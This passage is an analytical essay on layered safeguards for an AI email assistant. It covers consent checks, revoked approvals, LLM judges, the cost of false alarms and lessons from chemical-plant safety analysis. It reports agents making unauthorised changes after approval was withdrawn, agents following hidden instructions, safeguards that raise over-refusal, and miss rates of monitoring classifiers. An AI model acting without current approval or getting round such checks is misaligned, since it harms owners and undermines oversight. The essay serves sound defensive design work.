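Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice that they have lost permission. Agents worked on 18 tasks, with instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Each model did 36 such runs without a notice and 36 with one. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. The smaller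 model Gemma 4 31B still made 10 unauthorised changes after a notice, down from 34.

In some of the runs without a notice, the agent couldn't find out about the change. But giving it a tool to look up the current status didn't always help. GPT used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made only 2 unauthorised changes, whereas Sonnet used it in 12 and made 22. The email assistant should therefore tell the model when the owner withdraws consent, rather than rely on the model to check, so that the model can stop or find another plan.

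Delay is only part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 5 of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the program ran. For example, a program might show the user a command, then run it with arguments it hadn't shown. Fixing these 12 required comparing the approval with the exact action, which a faster check wouldn't have done.

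An approval can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent with two sessions open. One session got permission to overwrite a file, but before it did so, the other saved a newer version. The program confirmed that the user, file, operation and permission were all still valid, then overwrote the newer work. When they tied each approval to a particular version of the file, the program blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a controlled test. Similarly, permission to empty a folder of 40 newsletters shouldn't cover messages that arrive later.

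A system can wrongly allow an action if different approvals satisfy different conditions. Suppose the owner approves emptying that folder when it contains 40 messages. Another 12 arrive, she approves deleting all 52, and then she withdraws the second approval. A careless check might still allow the deletion of all 52 because she has an active approval (the first) and one of her approvals matches the folder's current contents (the second). But no active approval covers all 52 messages. Santos-Grueiro addresses this by requiring a single approval to meet every condition. A designer who uses the Right-to-Act protocol has to add the same requirement.

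Checking consent and deleting the messages in one indivisible step is harder when separate services hold the consent record and the mailbox. In that case, the consent service can issue a short-lived reservation that permits one specific deletion, once. The mail service uses up the reservation as it deletes the messages. However, a reservation can outlast the consent behind it. If the service issues one at 9:10:00 for 30 seconds and the owner withdraws her consent at 9:10:05, the deletion can still happen until 9:10:30. A shorter limit reduces this risk but makes the reservation more likely to expire before a slow mail service can use it.

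Time limits are especially weak against a fast agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the time limit. An assistant that deletes 10 messages a second and rechecks its approval once a minute could delete up to 600 messages after the approval is withdrawn. If it rechecks after every 5 deletions instead, it can delete at most 5, however fast it works.

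Frequent checks may stop a task halfway. For deletion, that is usually what the owner wants, since she keeps whatever remains. For a task such as moving a folder between accounts, the assistant may have to undo the completed part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeated requests can cause approval fatigue. Rereading the record avoids this because the assistant doesn't have to ask her again.

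Two copies of the assistant can also use the same consent at the same time. If the owner permits one deletion, each copy might read the record, find the permission unused and go ahead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same problem for purchasing agents that share an allowance. It proposes checking what remains and reserving it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

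### One definition of the rule or several

The three stages could share one definition of the consent rule, or programmers could write a separate version for each. Separate versions can become inconsistent, which is part of the reason for Meyer's advice to test each condition only once. Errors in one version may also go unnoticed. In Claude Code on Windows, a hook that looks for a protected folder written with forward slashes never finds it, because Claude Code supplies paths with backslashes. A hook that checks only Bash commands never runs if the agent uses PowerShell instead.

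Under the strictest-verdict rule, a stricter version of the safety rule can make up for one that is too lenient, but only if both are applied to the same action. If the assistant changes the action after selection and only the veto stage checks the result, no other check can catch what a lenient version there misses. Designers should therefore update the veto stage's version first when they tighten the safety rule.

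A shared definition of "intervention" keeps the three stages consistent, but a mistake in it affects all of them, as does a wrong entry in the consent record. If the definition leaves out moving messages to the trash, every check lets the assistant do this without consent, even when all the checks run again on the final command.

Sharing the code doesn't otherwise have to weaken enforcement. Santos-Grueiro found that one program shared by several services was as safe as checks built separately into each service when both enforced the same rule. The services still had to confirm permission at the moment of the change.

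Two programmers could also write the rule separately in Cedar but run only one version, after comparing the two with a solver, a program that reasons about all possible requests at once. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that tests cover only a limited number of cases, whereas a solver can decide whether two policies permit exactly the same requests. If one programmer forgot about the trash folder, the policies would differ, and the programmers could correct the mistake before using the agreed version at every stage.

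The solver can't find a mistake that both programmers made, and people who work separately often make the same mistakes. It also can't determine what the owner meant by "the old newsletters can go". If the assistant uses an LLM judge to interpret such remarks, it should run the judge as a separate check alongside the shared rule. The judge should be able to block or escalate a deletion, but not to allow one that has no entry in the consent record.

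## When another check is worth its cost

If any check can block an action, an extra check that works as designed can only stop more violations. But it also blocks some permitted actions, and someone has to pay for it and maintain it. Designers therefore need a way to decide when to stop adding checks.

### The test

An extra check is worth adding if the harm it newly prevents in a year exceeds its cost for that year:

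N × (m₀ − m₁) × H > R + F × c

N is the number of violations that reach the checks in a year. The existing checks together miss a share m₀ of them, and the new check lowers that share to m₁. H is the average harm of a violation in dollars. R is the yearly cost of running the new check, F is the number of permitted actions that only the new check blocks, and c is the cost of each such false alarm.

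Solving for H gives the break-even harm, above which the check is worth its cost:

H* = (R + F × c) / (N × (m₀ − m₁))

This is consistent with treating consent as a hard constraint, because the constraint applies to the assistant, which must not trade the owner's consent for storage space. The assistant's designer has a limited budget and no perfect check available, so they have to decide how much to spend on reducing misses.

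H should include harm to people who don't pay for the check, such as a spouse who shares the mailbox, because a company that counts only its own losses will add too few checks. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that an agent's mistakes can hurt people who had no part in the decision to use it.

### An illustrative example

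Suppose a company runs the email assistant for many owners. In a year, the assistant proposes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 would break the consent rule. One LLM judge checks every proposed action. The company could add either a rule layer or a second judge.

The miss rates in this example come from Yang's tests on dangerous actions, with Opus as the first judge and Haiku as the second. Rates for missing consent could be quite different. The costs are invented. Each addition costs $30,000 a year to run and blocks an additional 1 per cent of the 99,000 permitted actions. Each of these 990 false alarms wastes $20 of someone's time, which brings the total for each addition to $49,800.

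| | Judge alone | Judge and rule layer | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations let through | 105 | 13 | 52 |
| Violations newly stopped | – | 92 | 53 |
| Break-even harm per violation | – | $541 | $940 |

Whether the company should buy either addition depends on how much harm an average violation does:

| Average harm | Yearly net benefit of the rule layer | Yearly net benefit of the second judge |
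|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$40,600 | −$44,500 |
| $700 | $14,600 | −$12,700 |
| $2,000 | $134,200 | $56,200 |

The rule layer's figure of 13 violations is uncertain, but the break-even harm only varies from about $500 to $630 across the plausible range of 5 to 26 violations.

At $2,000 per violation, either addition is worth buying alone, but the second judge isn't worth adding to the rule layer. The rule layer leaves only 13 violations, so even a second judge that caught them all would break even only at about $3,800 per violation.

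The number of violations matters just as much. If a better model or an early check reduced the 1,000 violations to 100, the rule layer would stop about 9 that the other checks miss, and its break-even harm would rise to about $5,400. A check may therefore no longer be worth its cost after the model improves.

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a stricter limit on spending. They rely on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding in information security that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. With 105 violations getting past the first judge, $49,800 is within that limit only if the average harm per violation is at least $1,290.

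The limit is higher than the rule layer's break-even harm because Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy protection in any amount. A company that has to buy the whole rule layer or none of it is still better off buying it if the average harm is $600. But it should first find out whether a cheaper version would catch most of the same violations.

### Why a check's own accuracy is the wrong input

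The formula doesn't use the new check's own miss rate. Alone, the rule layer misses 13.4 per cent of violations and the second judge, Haiku, misses 10.5 per cent, so a company that compared these figures would buy the second judge. If it also assumed that the checks miss violations independently, it would expect 11 violations to get through with the second judge added and 14 with the rule layer added. The estimate for the rule layer is nearly right, but 52 violations actually get through with the second judge. The company would therefore calculate a break-even harm of $530 for the second judge instead of the true $940.

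Yang also measured what another check adds to three judges. On the stricter count, which treats an escalation as a miss, the rule layer caught 86 violations that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. Both figures are totals over the four possible groups of three judges. The cloud patterns that Yang added to the rule layer caught none of the violations that three judges had missed, so they would not have been worth paying for at a company with three judges.

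Measuring how much a new check would help the email assistant takes many test cases, because only violations that get past all the existing checks count. If those checks miss 13 violations in 1,000, a test with 1,000 violations leaves only 13 to try the new check on.

### False alarms add up

Because any one check can block an action, adding checks can stop more violations but can also block more permitted actions. If three independent checks each block 2 per cent of permitted actions, together they block 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). The email assistant would have about 5,800 permitted actions blocked in a year, compared with about 2,000 with a single check. Longer tasks are more likely to be blocked at some point. If blocks occurred independently, a task with 20 permitted actions would finish without a block 67 per cent of the time with one check, but only 30 per cent of the time with three.

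Checks that overlap catch fewer violations between them, but they also raise fewer false alarms in total. If all three checks blocked the same permitted actions, the total false-alarm rate would stay at 2 per cent. A designer who chooses checks with different weaknesses should therefore expect each one to block mostly permitted actions that the others allow. In two of the collections, Yang's rule layer blocked 17 of 246 permitted actions, and each of the four main judges blocked at most one of those 17.

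At the measured false-alarm rate of 17 in 246, instead of 1 per cent, the rule layer would block about 6,800 permitted actions a year, and its break-even harm would rise from $541 to about $1,810. Haiku blocked 18 of 379 permitted actions, so its break-even harm would be at most about $2,340. That figure would be lower if Opus already blocked some of the same actions, and if Opus blocked more than about 30 per cent of them, Haiku would be better value than the rule layer. Some of the permitted actions in Yang's tests were deliberately confusing, so false alarms are probably rarer in everyday use. But a company still needs to measure both false alarms and misses to choose between the two checks.

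Running costs can be small in comparison. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, which raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5 per cent, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents. Reviewers credited the guardrails with preventing abnormal behaviour in 129 runs. But the agent left legitimate work unfinished in 55 runs, often because it gave up after a block when it could have continued safely. In seven runs, the guardrails introduced abnormal behaviour that the agent had not shown without them. A designer should subtract such cases from the violations that a check stops.

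A safeguard can make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests even if it blocks nothing itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, one of which was an added instruction to refuse. On its own, that instruction raised the chatbot's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 8 to 39.

### A filter that blocks only if both steps object

A designer can require two checks to flag an action before it is blocked, rather than letting either check block it alone. If the checks are independent and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of permitted actions, this reduces false alarms to 0.04 per cent. But a violation gets through if either check misses it. If each misses 10 per cent of violations, together they miss 19 per cent.

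Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code checks actions in up to two steps. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons about the same information before answering and can reverse the block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first step alone blocked 8.5 per cent of permitted actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, adding the second step raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

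If the email assistant's classifier had the rates from real use, the second step would prevent about 8,000 false alarms a year but let through 104 more violations. At $20 per false alarm, the step would save about $160,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the average violation caused less than about $1,540 of harm.

This limit depends heavily on what a false alarm costs. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code is told why and usually finds another way to continue, so Anthropic equates the cost of a false alarm with that of a single retry. If a retry costs $1 instead of $20, the second step is worthwhile only for violations that do less than $77 of harm. Cheap retries therefore weaken the case for a second step, though an agent blocked at every twelfth action would also be slow and might give up on some tasks.

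When combining verdicts, a designer should count this kind of filter as one check, because its second step would otherwise break the rule that any block is final. For the same reason, the lookup in the consent record should stay outside the filter.

### Testing new rules before adding them

Designers often respond to a failure by adding a rule against it. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding every such rule with adding only those that passed a test. An AI seller negotiated prices with simulated buyers, some of whom tried to get payment details out of it, take over its role or waste its time. Shi and colleagues instructed the seller to be easily manipulated so that it would commit enough violations to study. Before each reply took effect, a controller checked it against fixed constraints, such as a minimum price, and a bank of learned rules.

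A language model wrote a rule after each failure in 60 practice negotiations, producing 26 candidates. Shi and colleagues tested each one on three hostile and three ordinary buyers. To pass, a rule had to catch at least one violation, leave none and block no additional safe replies. Only three rules passed, all of them about payment privacy. Of the 23 that failed, 20 left some violations, 13 blocked more safe replies and 12 never caught anything, with some failing in more than one way. One plausible rule that failed required the controller to refuse claims of authority that the system couldn't verify, but the seller committed the same number of violations with the rule as without it.

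In the first comparison, the seller faced nine hostile and three ordinary buyers. It committed violations against five of the hostile buyers with the fixed constraints alone, and against three with either set of learned rules. Only the set with all the candidates blocked safe replies, and it blocked four.

Larger tests used two different models, Qwen and Claude, to run the negotiations:

| Learned rules | Hostile negotiations with a violation (Qwen / Claude) | Ordinary negotiations with a safe reply blocked (Qwen / Claude) |
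|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% / 52.8% | 0% / 0% |
| All 26 candidates | 28.9% / 30.6% | 13.3% / 16.7% |
| The 3 that passed | 31.1% / 25.0% | 0% / 0% |

The other 23 rules did not clearly prevent any more violations, but they hindered ordinary customers. The three tested rules also blocked 10 safe replies with Qwen and 14 with Claude, all in negotiations with hostile buyers.

The difference in false alarms is uncertain because, with Qwen, the rate for the full set varied from 0 to 26.7 per cent over three repeats. The full set was also much larger, so some of its false alarms may come from the number of rules rather than their quality. Even so, a short trial on six buyers was enough to remove many rules that did nothing useful.

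Another of their experiments shows how much the system's response to a block matters. Two versions of the controller both prevented every violation of the fixed constraints. When the controller only blocked bad replies, 60 per cent of negotiations ended in a valid deal, compared with 94 per cent when it replaced them with permitted ones, for example by raising a price to the minimum. For the email assistant, a block that leads straight to a request for approval would similarly be less disruptive than one that ends the task.

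### Delay, upkeep and checks that users switch off

Some checks take much longer than others. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safeguards for AI-controlled robots on safe tasks. A purely rule-based safeguard barely slowed the robots, while the three slowest safeguards made tasks take 4.7, 15 and 20 times as long.

The same study suggests that a check's false-alarm rate depends on where it runs. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.4 per cent at the planning stage. A designer who knows a judge's false-alarm rate at the email assistant's veto stage therefore can't assume that a copy at the proposal stage would have the same rate.

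If a second judge takes one second per action, it adds about 28 hours of waiting to 100,000 actions. The delay hardly matters for a cleanup that runs overnight, but it matters to an owner who is watching the screen. The assistant should run the slow judge before it looks up the consent record, in case the owner withdraws her approval while the judge is running.

Anthropic avoids some of the delay by not running the classifier on actions such as reading files or editing files inside the user's project. The email assistant could skip its judge when it sorts a list of candidates and run it only on commands that change something.

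Extra computation doesn't reliably make an agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested safeguards that predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Across seven models and two test environments, relying more on predictions did not steadily improve safety. It also made the agents much more expensive to run and sometimes reduced the number of tasks they completed. Some of the safety gains remained even when the predictions were corrupted. A safeguard can therefore appear to work even if its most expensive part contributes little, so a designer should test it with that part removed or scrambled before paying for it.

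Every check also needs upkeep, including whenever something around it changes. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to put four defences around an AI agent's memory. Wrapping one defence in another cut off a component that ranked stored memories, and it failed on every question until the researchers repaired it. They noticed because it crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a normal result.

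An LLM judge may need retesting even if its recorded version stays the same. When Yang collected Sonnet's verdicts again under different conditions, Sonnet's false alarms rose from 6 to 76 of 379 permitted actions. In the example, such a rise would increase the yearly cost of false alarms from about $31,000 to almost $400,000. A judge's running cost should therefore include regular retesting.

Users who get tired of false alarms may turn the checks off. For this reason, *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a layered security design for AI agents, treats the false-alarm rate as the most important drawback in practice, and compares the problem to what happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. Claude Code has a setting that disables all permission requests. Anthropic introduced its classifier partly for people who used that setting to escape constant interruptions.

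Adding a useful check can do harm if its false alarms lead owners to turn checks off. With one judge, 105 of the email assistant's 1,000 violations get through, and adding the rule layer cuts this to 13. But suppose the violations are spread evenly among the owners, and the extra false alarms lead some owners to turn off both checks. If more than about 9 per cent do this, more violations get through than with the judge alone. If the company adds a second judge instead of the rule layer, the figure is under 6 per cent. A company can reduce this danger by letting owners relax the judge without disabling the consent lookup.

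### How the chemical industry decides how many safeguards suffice

The chemical industry has a standard method for deciding whether a plant needs another safeguard, called layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s. LOPA became common at British fuel depots after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed and the vapour exploded.

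In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers start with a target instead of a price. They choose one kind of accident and decide how rare it must be. They estimate how often each cause occurs, multiply this by the probability that each layer of protection fails, and add up the results for all the causes. If the total is above the target, they add a layer or improve an existing one and calculate again.

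Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an accident like Buncefield, with illustrative figures. A depot fills its petrol tank 50 times a year, and workers connect the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires the vapour to ignite (a probability of 0.8) in calm weather (0.03). Three layers stand in the way: an alarm with an operator who responds to it, a separate check by a second operator, and an automatic shut-off. Each fails one time in ten. The expected frequency of explosions from this cause is therefore:

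0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 per year

The target is once in ten million years. For this cause alone, the depot needs a fourth layer that fails at most one time in 60. But with the four other causes, such as a faulty level gauge, an explosion would happen about once in 46,000 years, so the fourth layer can fail at most one time in 219. A company that looked only at the worst cause would buy a safeguard nearly four times too weak. Similarly, the email assistant's designer has to add up the chances that it will delete messages without approval because a model misread a remark, a stranger hid an instruction in an email, or a search returned extra messages.

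LOPA also requires the layers to be independent. In the example, the alarm gets its reading from the level gauge, so Chambers gives it no credit when the gauge itself causes the accident. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge that reads the conversation summary should get no credit when the summary left out the owner's instruction.

Companies don't always apply this requirement well. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven LOPA studies of fuel depots in detail. Most contained some inappropriate or very uncertain data, and some handled dependence between causes and layers inconsistently. Only one included a test of how its result would change if an estimate was wrong, and that test varied just one estimate.

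The method is also harder to apply to complex systems. HSL, the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, warned in a 2016 presentation that LOPA doesn't suit systems whose parts often fail together, and that operators are difficult to treat as independent because they both run the plant and respond to its alarms. According to *Cyber LOPA* (2020), a plant's control system and safety system also can't be assumed to be independent once cyberattacks are possible.

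These problems are serious for LLM judges, which often miss the same violations. Designers can still use LOPA's targets if they measure joint miss rates instead of multiplying individual ones. Suppose the company will accept no more than 5 violations a year. The judge and rule layer let 13 through, so it needs another safeguard that stops at least 8 of them. A judge that catches 90 per cent of ordinary violations might not manage this, because these 13 have already got past two checks.

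A target suits the consent rule better than a price if nobody can agree on what a violation costs. The company still has to justify its target, and should compare the cost of reaching it with the cost of other ways to protect owners.

### Which rules to check more than once

Under the formula for break-even harm, a second check is worth adding when the harm is severe and the check takes few resources to run and rarely blocks legitimate work. Rules against irreversible harm are good candidates because nobody can reduce the harm afterwards. The second check must also catch violations that the first one misses, which usually requires different evidence.

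Permanent deletion of an owner's messages meets all these conditions. The owner may lose messages she can't replace, and code can compare the message identifiers in the command with those in the consent record at almost no cost. If the record is reliable, the check will seldom block a deletion she has approved. Suppose the check costs $3,000 a year and causes 100 false alarms at $20 each. Even if it stops only five violations that the judge missed, it is worth its cost if each would have done more than $1,000 of harm.

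A few terrible cases can justify a check on their own. If 999 violations in 1,000 do $20 of harm and one destroys the only copy of a document worth $1 million, the average harm per violation, H, is about $1,020. A company that estimated H from a hundred ordinary complaints would probably put it at $20 and reject a check that it should buy.

Moving messages to the trash also breaks the consent rule, but the owner can usually restore them. The exact lookup takes so little compute that it is still worth running on every such command. A second LLM judge is harder to justify because it takes more compute and prevents less harm here.

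Sending a message to a new recipient is a harder case. The assistant can't take the message back, and the harm may be severe, but people often write to new recipients. A second check that blocked every unfamiliar address would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. The company could instead apply the check only to messages that contain attachments or private data.

A broad rule such as "do nothing the owner would object to" is poorly suited to repeated checks, even though breaking it can do serious harm. Only a model or a person can apply it, and either would often raise false alarms. Two models would also often misread the same remark. The designer would do better to identify the dangerous actions that code can recognise and check for those twice.

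The same reasoning applies to asking the owner. In a simple model by Darapaneni and colleagues, a person should review every action if the expected harm of leaving one unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it. Suppose a violation does $2,000 of harm and the judge and rule layer let 13 violations through a year. Over roughly 100,000 actions, the expected harm is 26 cents per action. If a request takes a minute of the owner's time, worth perhaps 50 cents, asking about every action costs more than it saves, even before approval fatigue makes her answers less reliable. Asking is worthwhile for permanent deletions, where the harm per action may be many times higher.

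Even below that threshold, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile under the model, because an unreviewed mistake may repeat. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that follows a hidden instruction on a seller's web page and overpays by 20 per cent on forty orders before the monthly review. They have not measured how fast errors spread in real systems, so the model can't determine how many actions to review. But for an email assistant that can delete hundreds of messages in a minute, a monthly review would be far too late.
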